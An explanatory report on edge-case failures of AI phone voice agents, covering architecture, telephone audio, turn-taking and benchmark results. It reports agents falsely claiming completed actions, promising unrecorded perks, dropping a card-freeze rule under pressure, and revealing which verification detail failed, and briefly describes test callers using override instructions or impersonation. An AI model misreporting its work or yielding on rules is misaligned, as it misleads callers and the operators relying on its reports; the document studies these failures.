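# Edge-case failures of AI voice agents in live phone calls, and why they are hard to eliminate

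## How a voice agent handles a call and where it can break down

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and can act on it, for example by booking an appointment or changing an account. Unlike older phone menus, which offer a fixed list of choices ("press 2 for billing"), it lets the caller say anything in any order. A large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, works out what to say and do next. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes banks that route card requests through voice agents and clinics that use them for intake and reminders.

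Engineers build these agents in two main ways. A cascade has three separate stages: speech recognition turns the caller's audio into text, a language model decides on a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without requiring a text stage in between.

### One request through a cascade

Fiona Marsh, an invented caller, rings her surgery from the kitchen and says, "Could you move my Tuesday appointment to Thursday... no, sorry, Friday."

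The agent first receives the call as low-quality audio. A conventional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second, typically in slices of 20 milliseconds. *The Voice on the Line* (Zolkepli, 2026) points out that the caller's microphone also picks up everyone nearby. Noise suppression removes sounds other than speech but keeps every voice, so it does not help with voices from a radio or a child at the table. On 265 real recordings with a second person talking, a standard recogniser got 23% of the words wrong, and nearly all of those errors were other people's words.

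The next step is voice activity detection, which decides from the audio whether someone is speaking. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce tutorial whose example is a hospital receptionist, uses a two-megabyte detector that judges each 32-millisecond slice of audio in under a millisecond. The detector's output moves the agent between idling, listening, processing and speaking. If it detects speech while the agent is talking, the agent stops and listens again. This allows barge-in, where one party starts to speak while the other is still talking. A detector this simple cannot distinguish Fiona from her radio, or a real interruption from a backchannel, a short "mm-hmm" that shows attention without claiming the turn.

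Transcription runs while Fiona talks. The recogniser issues partial transcripts and revises them as more audio arrives, and only the final version goes to the language model. At the same time, the system performs endpointing, which means deciding when the caller has finished a turn and the agent may speak. If the agent treats Fiona's pause after "Thursday" as the end of her turn, it will look for a slot on the wrong day. Some agents wait for a set length of silence, and others add a small model that judges whether the turn is over. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an account by two OpenAI engineers, explains that an agent cuts the caller off if it guesses too early and feels slow if it guesses too late.

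The language model then receives its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the tools it may use, all as text. If the recogniser lost a word, the model cannot recover it from the sound. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*. They had two cascades and one speech-to-speech model negotiate freight rates with a program that played recorded lines in the haulier's role. In one line the haulier corrects himself, from eighteen thousand pesos to eighteen thousand five hundred. The "five hundred" appeared in only 6 of the 26 transcripts from the cascades. In eleven replies the agent took the figure to be eighteen thousand, and in all eleven cases the transcript lacked the "five hundred".

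To move Fiona's appointment, the model must make tool calls, which are instructions to another system, such as a database, to look something up or change it. With the tools in the Salesforce example, it would probably need four: find the patient, check Friday, cancel Tuesday and book the new slot. The surrounding program runs each tool call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until the model replies in words. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) explains that a conventional cascade cannot run any tool until the caller has finished speaking, the transcript is settled and the model has made a request. In the freight tests, replies that involved a tool call took about a second longer than those that did not.

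The last step is speech synthesis. A buffer collects the model's output until it reaches the end of a sentence, ignoring periods in abbreviations like "Dr.", and then sends that sentence to the synthesizer. The caller hears the first sentence while the model is still writing the second. Qiu and colleagues estimate that this overlap cuts the wait from about 1.6 seconds to 0.9.

Published speeds for the whole sequence can omit part of the caller's wait. The tutorial reports 755 milliseconds to first audio, but that figure covers only the time to the model's first word, the completion of its first sentence and speech synthesis. It leaves out transcription and the silence before the agent decides to answer. Popoca Moran and colleagues timed the wait from the listener's end, from the haulier's last word to the first substantive reply. The median wait was 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for their two cascades,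 and the software's own timings were 9% and 22% lower than the actual wait.

### What a speech-to-speech model changes

A model that takes audio directly has access to tone and pacing, which a transcript would discard. Direct audio input does not by itself change how the system handles turn-taking. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI's first speech-to-speech system still waited for a separate detector to signal the end of the caller's turn. Its successor, GPT-Live, is full duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and the voice model itself decides when to talk.

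GPT-Live still relies partly on text, though. It hands lookups and account changes to a separate text model, which in the freight tests worked from a transcript, as the cascades did. Popoca Moran and colleagues found errors in 2.9% of spoken sums in GPT-Live's transcripts, against about 13% in each cascade's. GPT-Live's median wait was 2.4 seconds. Its lead over the faster cascade was too small to distinguish from zero, because the audio spent about 1.4 seconds travelling through OpenAI's service and back.

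A model that can talk while a tool runs may speak before it has the tool's result. In 65% of the cases where GPT-Live needed a tool's decision on a price or a perk (such as priority on the next route), it started speaking before the result arrived. In 61 of its 77 calls, it promised at least one perk that the tool had not recorded, while the two cascades did so in 16 and 20 of theirs. The gap is wide, though nobody tested the counts statistically. Faults in such a model are also harder to trace because engineers can't inspect its internal stages, whereas they can read a cascade's transcript to see where an error entered.

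The first phone voice agents were cascades, and cascades remain common. In March 2026 Qiu and colleagues wrote that all production voice agents used them, and *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes most practical systems as cascades. That was changing by the summer, when Meyer and colleagues found speech-to-speech models and hybrids in production alongside cascades. In September OpenAI opened its full-duplex model, GPT‑Live‑1, to outside developers, with support for phone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

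### Why a call forgives less than a text chat

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares conversation to a piano duet, in which the players have to agree on the piece and also come in at the right moments. On the paper's account, which the notes site Garden Patch summarises, an utterance is complete only once the other person has given some evidence of understanding it. How easy that is depends on the medium. Phone calls lack two of the properties the paper lists, reviewability (the parties can look back at what passed between them) and revisability (they can correct a message before sending it), both of which text chat has.

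A voice agent also has to reply quickly. People on the phone usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, so after four seconds of silence, which would mean little in a chat window, the caller may wonder whether the line has gone dead, start again, and talk over the agent's reply. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) notes that a text agent can think silently for as long as it needs. A voice agent that thinks for longer leaves the caller waiting in silence.

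Traditional phone lines carry only frequencies between 300 hertz and 3.4 kilohertz. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* (Monson, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) traces the limit partly to early listening tests at Bell Laboratories, in which people still identified about 95% of speech sounds with everything above 4 kilohertz removed. Some sounds lose more than others. In one classic set of measurements, the energy of "s" peaked between 3 and 8 kilohertz and that of "f" around 8 or 9, so a phone line removes much of what separates them. According to *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, listeners need 5 kilohertz or more to tell "s" from similar consonants when the speaker is a woman or a child. They can work out the sound from context in an ordinary sentence, but not in a surname or a booking code. Newer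 wideband calls, sold as "HD voice", extend the range to at least 7 kilohertz.

A caller may also hang up without knowing that the call failed, because there is nothing to reread. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) used simulated callers, programs that play the customer with a set goal and set facts. They declared their goal met on 2,072 calls, but a check of what the agent had said and done found that it had not been met on 54% of those calls. Real callers might be more suspicious, but they cannot see the company's records during the call either.

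A call can fail even when its transcript looks fine. In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) tested 13 configurations of a billing agent and found that a third of the failed calls failed only on timing, through long silences or repeated talking over the caller.

### Classes of breakdown

Six classes cover what can go wrong from the caller's side. All the examples are invented.

| Class of breakdown | Example |
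|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The caller gives her name as Marsh; the agent searches for "Marks" and finds no such patient. |
| Badly timed speech or silence | The caller pauses halfway through a card number and the agent starts talking. |
| Rude or unsuitable manner | A man rings to cancel his late wife's appointment and the agent replies, "Great, happy to help!" |
| Wrong or missing action | The agent cancels Tuesday's appointment and never books Friday's. |
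| False report of an action | The agent says "You're booked in for Friday" and has sent nothing to the diary. |
| Dropped connection or failed handover | The caller asks for a person, hears a ringing tone, and the line goes dead. |

The mix of causes behind failed calls varies with the task. When *τ-Elicitation* (2026) had agents collect details such as names and phone numbers, reviewers attributed 42 of 81 agent failures to transcription and 16 to faulty logic. Ray and colleagues, whose simulated customers wanted orders changed and bills explained, found logical errors at least as common as transcription errors. Perfect speech recognition would therefore still leave many wrong actions. *PRISM* (2026), which draws on 35 business agents, lists typical ones: the agent skips a required check, breaks an explicit rule, takes steps out of order, or jumps straight to the end. In such cases the model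 has the correct information but does not follow the procedure.

False reports deserve their own class because a caller who is wrongly told that a booking succeeded will hang up instead of trying again. Meyer and colleagues compared what agents said with the record of their tool calls and found at least 27 clear mismatches across ten of the eleven systems. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the record showed only one replacement request and no cancellation. The 27 mismatches are a small share of the 1,290 failed checks, though the count was deliberately conservative.

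In the same study, 55 of 3,300 calls failed to connect, 33 of them because one system's speech synthesiser crashed before the greeting. Passing a call from the agent to a human, called a handover, is often the right outcome. The process breaks down only when a caller needs a handover and does not get one, or is lost during the transfer. Call centres often quote containment, the share of calls an automated system finishes without a handover, but a high figure can include callers who should have reached a person.

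Automated tests cover manner less than any other class of failure. Ray and colleagues did not measure tone, and the closest item on Baali and Raj's list of failures is long-windedness.

One call can involve several classes of failure. In one of the freight tests, the haulier asked for 18,000 pesos, but the recogniser dropped the figure. The agent began to raise its offer, and the haulier's recorded voice said "Ok" over it, as listeners do. The agent then stopped speaking, registered a deal at 16,500 and hung up. Its log contained the full offer, including a final request for confirmation that the haulier never heard, followed directly by the "Ok". Of the 30 calls that tested talking over the two cascades, both on default settings, 5 ended in deals of this kind.

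### What counts as an edge case

An edge case is a call with an uncommon combination of speaker, surroundings and request, which design and testing may have missed. Each element can be common on its own, such as a regional accent, a television in the background or a change of mind halfway through a sentence. Testing the elements separately does not reliably predict how an agent will handle them together. For one provider's agent in Ray and colleagues' tests, the separate effects of noise, accents and livelier turn-taking on task completion added up to a drop of 16 percentage points, but the drop was 10 points when all three were combined.

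Whether an accent is "uncommon" also depends on the group of speakers. A Scottish accent is rare in a test built from American voices but normal on a phone line in Glasgow. If an agent fails on that accent in Glasgow, its testing has a gap, and describing the callers as edge cases would excuse that gap.

It is easy to confuse how rare a condition is, how often the agent fails under it, and how much harm follows. If condition *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of calls and the agent fails in a fraction *f*ᵢ of them, the overall failure rate is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ over all conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 calls in 1,000 come from people with impaired speech and the agent fails on 9 of them, while it fails on 50 of the other 990. The overall failure rate is 5.9%. If the agent served the first group as well as everyone else, the rate would fall to about 5.1%, a change that a manager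 watching the monthly average could easily miss. Yet for the callers with impaired speech, failure is close to certain, and calling back does not help because the agent will have the same trouble understanding them.

Averages hide differences even between common voices. Baali and Raj used four groups of synthetic speakers (British and American, male and female), and the worst-served group scored up to 15 points below the reference voice.

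Harm has to be included separately, as a weight *h*ᵢ on each failure, and it need not follow frequency. Impostors are presumably a small fraction of the people who call a billing line, yet one success can expose an account. Baali and Raj grade each type of failure from cosmetic to critical, regardless of how often it occurs. An over-long answer ranks lowest, a reply that takes more than three seconds ranks in the middle, and an account change for an unverified caller ranks highest. How severe a failure must be for the call to count as failed is a matter of judgement. Moving that threshold from "degraded experience" to "material risk" raised the agents' average score by about 37 points on the same set of calls.

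## Simulated calls: how often agents complete the task

A recording of a live call is seldom enough to tell whether the agent did its job. The caller may never say clearly what they want, and outsiders can't see the company's records. Researchers avoid both problems by simulating the call. They invent the caller and the records, so they know what should have changed by the end of the call.

### How a simulated call works

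To test the agent at Fiona Marsh's surgery, a researcher would set up a diary with Fiona booked on Tuesday and a free slot on Friday, and write down how the diary should look after the call. They would also write a brief with Fiona's details, what she wants, and what she will accept if Friday is full. A language model would play Fiona from this brief, which the agent never sees, and a speech synthesiser would voice each line. The agent would reply and make its tool calls on a fresh copy of the diary for each test, so an error in one test cannot affect the next.

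The simplest check compares the database after the call with the expected one. Ray and colleagues score calls this way, and use a language model to check anything the agent had to tell the caller. But the database can be correct even if the agent handled the call badly. For example, an agent might read account details to an impostor and then make the right change. Meyer and colleagues therefore give a grading model the transcript, every tool call and whatever the database returned. The model marks one to three prewritten statements as passed or failed, and the call counts as complete only if all of them pass.

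OpenAI's guide to evaluating voice agents begins with two simpler tests, single spoken requests and replayed recordings, before moving to a simulated caller. Replaying a recording can show whether the agent copes with real audio, but a recording can't reply when the agent asks an unexpected question.

Ray and colleagues tried to make the audio resemble a phone call. Their software mixes the caller's synthetic voice with chatter or traffic, adds an occasional bark or ringing phone, drops about 2% of the audio and compresses the rest to phone-line quality. Every two seconds, it uses a language model to decide whether the caller should interrupt. Simulated time runs independently of real time, so a slow but capable model can play the caller. Unlike a real caller, the simulated one reads the agent's words as text, so it never mishears them.

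### The same tasks in text and in speech

Ray and colleagues' test used 278 tasks from an existing test of text agents: 114 on shop orders, 50 on flights and 114 on phone contracts. GPT-5, set to reason before answering, completed 85% of the 278 tasks in text.

Three speech-to-speech models then attempted the same tasks with the same tools and company rules. When the caller had a clear American voice, was in a quiet room and did not interrupt, Google's model completed 31% of the tasks, OpenAI's 49% and xAI's 51%. With noise, varied accents and livelier turn-taking, the scores fell to 26%, 35% and 38% respectively.

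Most of the loss therefore appeared before anyone added noise. The share of the gap that speech alone causes is unknown, because GPT-5 is also a stronger reasoner than the models inside those voice agents, and nobody tested one underlying model with both text and speech. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason before answering, completed 54% of tasks, only three points more than the best voice agent on clean calls. On the phone-contract tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 34%, while xAI's voice agent completed 40% even on noisy calls.

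### The separate effects of noise, accents and turn-taking

To measure the effect of each difficulty separately, Ray and colleagues returned to clean calls about shop orders and added one difficulty at a time. On clean calls, Google's agent completed 45% of these tasks, OpenAI's 71% and xAI's 48%. The table shows the change from these rates in percentage points.

| Added to clean calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
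|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise and line faults | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Callers with varied accents | −1 | −11 | −18 |
| Interruptions and other lively turn-taking | −11 | −14 | +4 |
| All three | −15 | −26 | −10 |

On average, accents lowered task completion by 10 points, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4, but none of the three agents fit these averages well. A company whose callers have many accents would have had good reason to avoid xAI's model but not Google's.

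The small differences are weak evidence, because a score near 50% on 114 tasks has a standard error of almost five points on a single run. The apparent gain for xAI's agent from interruptions was presumably chance, and the four-point losses to noise could be too.

Another weakness of the accent results is that some of the effect may come from the caller's mood, pace or distance from the phone. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published caller descriptions adapted from the ones in this test in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The man from Dhaka has a strong Bengali accent, but he also speaks slowly and sounds far from the phone. The man with a French accent is hurried and annoyed.

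Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *EVA-Bench*. They tested 12 voice agents on tasks from airline, healthcare and IT helplines, and kept the caller's personality fixed when they changed the accent. French-accented speech cut task completion by an average of 10 points among cascades, while none of the three speech-to-speech models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. This agrees with Google's result above but conflicts with xAI's, so it doesn't establish that speech-to-speech models handle accents well in general. The study also tested only one accent, which came with a different synthetic voice.

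### Why 91 calls failed

Two reviewers went through 91 failed calls from Ray and colleagues' test and labelled the first serious error in each. They agreed on 76 before discussing the rest. They blamed the agent for 77 failures and the simulated caller for 14.

Of the agent's 77 errors, 29 were logical errors, such as breaking a rule or losing track of a request, and 26 were transcription errors. In 12, the agent made something up. In one of those calls, it said "I've updated your shipping address" without having made any tool call. In the remaining 10, the agent stopped responding or ran out of time.

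These proportions come from 91 selected calls and may not hold for failed calls in general. Of these, 43 came from tasks that two text models had solved and most of the voice agents had failed even on clean calls. The other 48 came from tasks that most of the voice agents had passed on clean calls and failed on realistic ones. At least two models had therefore managed each task in easier conditions, so the sample leaves out many of the tasks that are hard to reason about. Labelling the first error also favours mistakes made early in a call. Callers give their name and email address at the start, and agents often got these wrong even when the caller spelled them out. Verification then fails, and the agent never reaches the part where it might have reasoned badly. The choice of tasks and the labelling rule probably both make transcription errors look more important than they are across all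 failures.

Even so, agents got stuck most often at verification. *τ³-Bench*, an announcement from Sierra, where most of Ray's team works, describes how one misheard letter in a confirmation code can block every later step. It also describes agents that complete one part of a request and forget the rest.

### Scores for newer models

Voice agents have improved quickly on this test. Ray and colleagues later reported that the best score on realistic calls rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. The last 29 points came in about two months, when xAI released this model, which reasons before it answers.

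The score depends partly on who runs the test. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives a score of 52.1% for the same Grok model in a run by Artificial Analysis. The fifteen-point difference between the two runs is larger than the gap between many competing products.

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked Phonic 1.1 first with 82.8%, ahead of Phonic 1 (79.9%), Google's Gemini 4 Live (75.0%), OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 (74.5%) and Grok Voice 3.0 (71.6%). The OpenAI score depends heavily on which text model does the reasoning behind the voice. GPT-Live-1's other available setup, which uses a different text model at a lower reasoning setting, scored 59.3%.

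The scores of 38% in March and 83% in December should not be compared directly. Sierra has since issued version 2.0 of the test, which has 150 English-language tasks, a newer model playing the caller and twice as long to finish each call. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable, but its summary table does not show which version each score comes from. The older scores match those published for version 1.0. The newest agents are clearly much better than those from the spring, but it is hard to say by how much. The best agent still failed about one simulated call in six.

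### Keeping to the rules under pressure

A caller may also want something that the company's rules forbid. Meyer and colleagues tested this with 100 scripts for a fictional bank, whose voice agent can freeze, cancel, replace or activate a card. Eleven agents went through every script three times, for a total of 3,300 calls, and each completed between 43% and 71% of its calls.

In 32 of the scripts, the caller pressures the agent. Agents completed the task more often on these calls (73%) than on cooperative calls that needed several linked steps (52%). They failed much more often under some forms of pressure than others. Each row below is one script, which 11 agents each attempted three times.

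| What the caller does | Calls passed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a branch manager, to skip verification | 33 |
| Claims to be a bank employee | 32 |
| Speaks instructions meant to override the agent's own | 32 |
| Claims to have passed verification earlier | 29 |
| Asks which of the details was wrong | 13 |
| Impatiently tries to skip the offer to freeze the card | 13 |
| Keeps failing verification | 11 |
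| Probes for the name or address on file | 11 |
| Demands a replacement card without the freeze | 1 |

The agents were good at refusing requests from unverified callers, but many told the caller which detail had failed to match. This helps anyone trying to guess their way into an account.

The last row concerns a rule that the agent must deal with the freeze before it replaces a lost or stolen card. A freeze stops a thief from using the old card. When callers insisted on a replacement and refused the freeze, the agent followed the required order in 1 of 33 calls.

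That result comes from a single script, and the caller might well have been pleased with the outcome. Still, it shows that an agent can follow a rule on an ordinary call and drop it when a customer objects. The agents stayed firm when a request looked like fraud but gave way when it looked like a customer's preference.

The choice of models mattered a great deal. Two cascades in this test ran on Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice agents. The one that used a popular mix of speech and language models came first with 71%, while the one that used only NVIDIA's models came last with 43%. Crashes before the greeting explain some of that gap, but it was still 23 points among the calls that the agents answered.

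### Several requests in one call

Real callers often have more than one request. *VAmoS Part Deux*, largely by the same team, presents a harder test set on a utility company's billing line. Callers make two to four requests, such as checking a balance, recording a payment and switching to paperless bills. Half of the callers are angry, and most have background noise. Noise from a television was by far the hardest condition. The agent has 16 tools, and the software blocks all account access until the caller passes verification.

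Fourteen agents made 300 calls each, 4,200 in total. Completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 44.7%. The agents respected the limits on unverified callers in 99% of the graded calls but made the right account changes in only 55%. Part of this gap arises because the software enforces most of the verification rule, while making the right changes depended on the model.

Agents completed 56% of calls with two requests, 35% with three and 24% with four. Some lost an action the caller had confirmed, because the caller had moved on to the next request. But most of the fall can be explained without assuming that agents get worse as a call goes on. An agent with a constant 70% chance of getting each request right would complete 49% of calls with two requests, 34% with three and 24% with four.

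The comparison is rough because the longer calls didn't simply add requests to the shorter ones, and only six of the 100 tasks had two requests. Still, the arithmetic shows why an agent that seems adequate on simple errands can do poorly on a call with several.

All the agents failed the same three tasks. In each, the customer's ordinary bill was up to date but an instalment on a separate payment plan was overdue. The main account tool showed nothing owing on the bill, and the agents passed that on without checking the plan. A human clerk could make the same mistake, and the testers concede that they never showed the tasks could be solved.

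The Pipecat agent that ranked first in the bank test ranked last here, using the same three models. LiveKit, another framework, also used those models and completed the task in 29% of calls, compared with Pipecat's 17%, though the two had been within a percentage point of each other in the bank test. A company that chose its agent from the July ranking would have had little idea how it would perform on a different kind of call in September.

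### Peak and reliable performance

These figures are all averages over many calls, so they do not show whether an agent always completes certain tasks and always fails others, or whether its result on the same task varies from call to call.

Bogavelli and colleagues had each agent attempt each of 213 tasks five times. A call passed for accuracy if the agent left the database in the right state, kept to its instructions and the facts, and pronounced details such as codes and amounts correctly. They calculated three scores. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass. Pass@k is the share of tasks that pass at least once in *k* attempts, which shows what the agent can do at its best. Pass^k estimates the chance that the agent passes all *k* attempts at a task. It is the average of *p*ᵢᵏ over all tasks, where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of attempts at task *i* that pass.

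Two agents with the same pass@1 of 50% can have very different pass^5 scores. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^5 of 50%, while an agent with an independent 50% chance of passing each call has a pass^5 of 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

The cascade built around GPT-5.4 had results close to this example. It passed 50% of single attempts and succeeded at least once in five attempts on 81% of tasks, but its pass^5 was 22%. Across the 12 agents, the highest pass^5 was 28%, and the median gap between the peak and reliable scores was 44 percentage points.

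Even these reliability scores are slightly high. A task that the agent passes four times out of five counts as 0.8⁵, or 33%, in the average, although the agent failed it once.

In a statistical breakdown for some of the agents, most of the variation came from differences between attempts at the same task, and less came from the tasks or the grader. Similarly, in the utility calls, the median agent had both passes and failures on 45 of the 100 tasks, although the background noise also changed between attempts. So an agent that passes a task once in testing may well fail it on the next call. But a caller who rings back has a fair chance of a better result, if they know that the first call failed.

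### False reports of completed actions

Often they won't know. Of the utility calls that satisfied the simulated caller, 54% failed the check.

That percentage should not be read as the rate at which agents lie about their work, since a call could also fail because the agent left out a required figure or turned on paperless billing without first reading the email address back. Paperless billing came up in 73 of the 100 tasks. Some of the satisfied callers will have got what they wanted even though the agent didn't follow the proper procedure. Agents told others that their payment had been recorded when the agent had recorded the wrong amount or nothing.

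Counts of plainly false statements are much lower. Meyer and colleagues found 27 in the bank calls. Of these, 14 were claims with no tool call to support them, four contradicted what a tool had just returned, and nine announced something too early or misdescribed the state of the account. The team found them by reading the grader's explanations of failed checks, and only seven came from a check that directly tested whether the agent had told the truth. There were probably more that no check covered. In Ray and colleagues' sample, the 12 fabrications made up about a sixth of the agents' errors, but the tasks were chosen because voice agents failed them.

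Comparing databases also misses calls in which the agent reaches the correct result but breaks a policy or misstates something, such as a fee, along the way. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the right state on 74% of Bogavelli and colleagues' calls, but only 47% passed for accuracy as a whole, largely because of such errors.

People can also mistake a failed task for a completed one. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants did everyday tasks by voice with two unnamed agents and chose the one they preferred. The favourite, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 75% of its tasks, while the most successful agent completed 95%. Artificial Analysis noted that in some calls the agent sounded as though it had completed the task even though the tool call had failed.

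### Errors by simulated callers and graders

The caller and the grader are language models too, and both make mistakes. A simulated caller may leave out one of its requests, state a figure it was supposed to ask for, or hang up too soon.

How often testers find errors by the simulated caller depends on how they look for them. In tests of four agents by Bogavelli and colleagues, an automated check rejected and reran 12% of calls, nearly always because the caller had not followed its instructions. Seven human reviewers had found no fault in a sample of 50 calls. The simulated caller caused 15% of the 91 failures that Ray and colleagues examined.

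The utility test's scores exclude 402 of its 4,200 calls. The simulated caller had strayed from its script in 305 of them, the grader had misjudged 60, and the platform had lost 37. Only 36 of the excluded calls had passed, so leaving them out raised overall completion slightly, from 27.2% to 29.1%.

Excluding calls matters more for one agent, built on the Vapi platform. It said filler phrases while its tools ran, and simulated callers hung up on it despite instructions to wait. The testers removed 85 of its calls for this reason, which raised its score from 14.7% to 20.5% and moved it from last place to eleventh. If real callers would also have hung up, those calls were failures of the agent and should have been counted. Rerunning faulty calls could also hide an agent's failures, since a confusing agent may have caused the caller's error.

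Graders have been fairly accurate when testers checked them. Before the main run of the utility test, the team graded 97 calls with both ordinary code and a language model. The two agreed on 99.1% of 744 checks. Because a call passes only if every check does, agreement on whole calls was lower, at 85 out of 88. Across the two grading models the team tried, the language model was right in seven disagreements and the code in eight. The code sometimes misread spoken numbers, for instance by taking a postcode for a quantity, and the models missed evidence.

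Two graders can agree and both be wrong, so comparing them with people is better evidence of their accuracy. Bogavelli and colleagues made this comparison using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their graders scored between 0.78 and 0.85 against human annotators, who scored between 0.74 and 0.83 against each other. Meyer and colleagues relied on one grading model and had no human labels to compare it with.

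Auditors of the utility test checked 116 suspicious verdicts and found 43 calls wrongly marked as failures and one wrongly marked as a pass. A separate audit of 72 calls, half passes and half failures, found no errors. Grading mistakes may therefore make agents look slightly worse than they are.

A lenient name check had the opposite effect. The utility's verification tool accepted names that only sounded alike, and about three in ten passing calls (336) depended on that. A stricter check would have rejected those callers at first, though some might have got through by spelling their names.

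The expected answers can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults, including incorrect answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, on which Ray and colleagues' tasks are based. Sierra has since corrected many tasks after outside audits. Faulty answers are unlikely to explain the gap between text and voice, because GPT-5 still completed 83% of the airline tasks in the voice comparison.

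### Why these are not live failure rates

In a simulation, testers rather than live callers determine how common each kind of call is, and so how much it counts towards the overall failure rate.

In the utility test, the choice of tasks largely fixed the success rate in advance. The test's builders began with 112 single requests, of which a trial agent completed 84%. They combined these into 2,008 possible calls, used further trial runs to estimate how hard each would be, and mostly picked difficult ones. The estimates predicted an average success rate of 27% for the 100 tasks they chose, and the 14 agents went on to complete 29%. A utility company therefore cannot use this result to predict how many of its own calls will fail.

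The same model can score much higher on an easier test. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live completed 30.1% of Sierra's simulated tasks and 94.6% of everyday tasks with human callers, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas and a side dish for under $45. The scoring of the everyday tasks was also more lenient. It counted only the final tool calls, excused small misspellings of names that nobody had spelled out, and excluded conversations in which the participant had strayed from the task. The human callers are only one of several differences between the tests, and probably not the most important.

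Simulations are harsher than live service in some ways and milder in others. Every task in the utility test was designed for the agent to finish alone, so transferring a confused customer to a person counted as a failure, though a real company might consider it good service. The tests are milder in that the callers are easier to deal with. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their callers are more patient than real people and never forget anything, and that the tools in their tests respond instantly. Bogavelli and colleagues' callers do not deliberately interrupt. All of these callers have synthetic voices, and the tests in English don't measure how agents perform in other languages. Nobody has measured how much these differences offset each other.

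The companies behind this research also have a commercial interest in it. Sierra builds customer-service agents, ServiceNow (where Bogavelli's team works) sells business software that includes them, and Veris AI, the company behind both the bank and utility tests, sells simulated testing. Veris benefits if buyers believe agents need thorough testing before they go live. Its staff also wrote the software that connected each agent to the utility test, and faults in that software counted against the agents. Sierra and ServiceNow have published their test code, so others can rerun the calls. Veris has published the agents it tested, but the calls run on its own platform.

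## Experiments on mishearing: names, codes, accents and repair

Simulated calls most often got stuck at verification, where the agent has to get names, dates of birth and booking codes exactly right. An agent can miss one word in ten of a billing complaint and still understand it, but a single wrong letter in a surname may bring up somebody else's record.

### Why exact values are hard to hear

A speech recogniser looks for the most probable sequence of words that fits the sounds. In an ordinary sentence the surrounding words narrow the choice, but they help much less with a name. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, tested a version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recogniser, on conversations with thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. About 10% of the transcript was wrong, even though the men had good microphones and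 a quiet room. The recogniser wrote "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. Its errors included "Baffin", "Brazil" and "less time".

Familiar names in full sentences are easier to recognise. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current recognisers on messages dictated by one reader. They got 81–93% of the words in names right and 88–97% of other words, but the gap between names and other words was clearly more than chance for only one recogniser. The test used names like Maria and Notion, whereas a voice agent at a surgery has to recognise rarer names, often given as the caller's whole answer.

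Speech recognisers also have trouble with short answers. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers on English utterances of fewer than six words and measured word error rates between 39% and 74%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so one mistake in a two-word answer counts as 50%. People who listened to samples from the whole test set had an error rate of only 4.7%. Tay and colleagues suggest that short clips contain too little sound for recognisers to identify the words, so they guess likely phrases instead, and that training data often lacks such clips.

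If the agent asks the caller to spell the name, the sounds it has to recognise are even shorter. "B", "D", "P", "T" and "V" share a vowel and differ only in a brief consonant, and "S" and "F" are hard to tell apart on a phone line. Phone audio also makes whole sentences harder to recognise. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of spoken bank queries at NatWest, in which the average error was 6.0% on clean recordings, 12.9% at telephone quality and 20.0% with other people talking.

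### Doubt that never reaches the language model

A cascade's language model receives a transcript in which guesses look the same as words that came through clearly. Harrington and her colleagues marked 69 stretches of speech that they could not reliably make out. The recogniser produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the gap. Of all the wrong words it substituted, 26.5% sounded like the original and made sense in the sentence but changed its meaning, so a language model has little chance of detecting them.

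Haq and colleagues traced how speech recognition errors affected the assistant's tool calls. The recogniser transcribed one common retailer's name correctly in only 56.3% of 2,703 utterances. When "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" became "Hi Monte Santesco last year", the model made no tool call, and a customer could have asked again. But when the recogniser turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", the error went unnoticed, and the assistant confidently gave a spending total for the wrong number of days.

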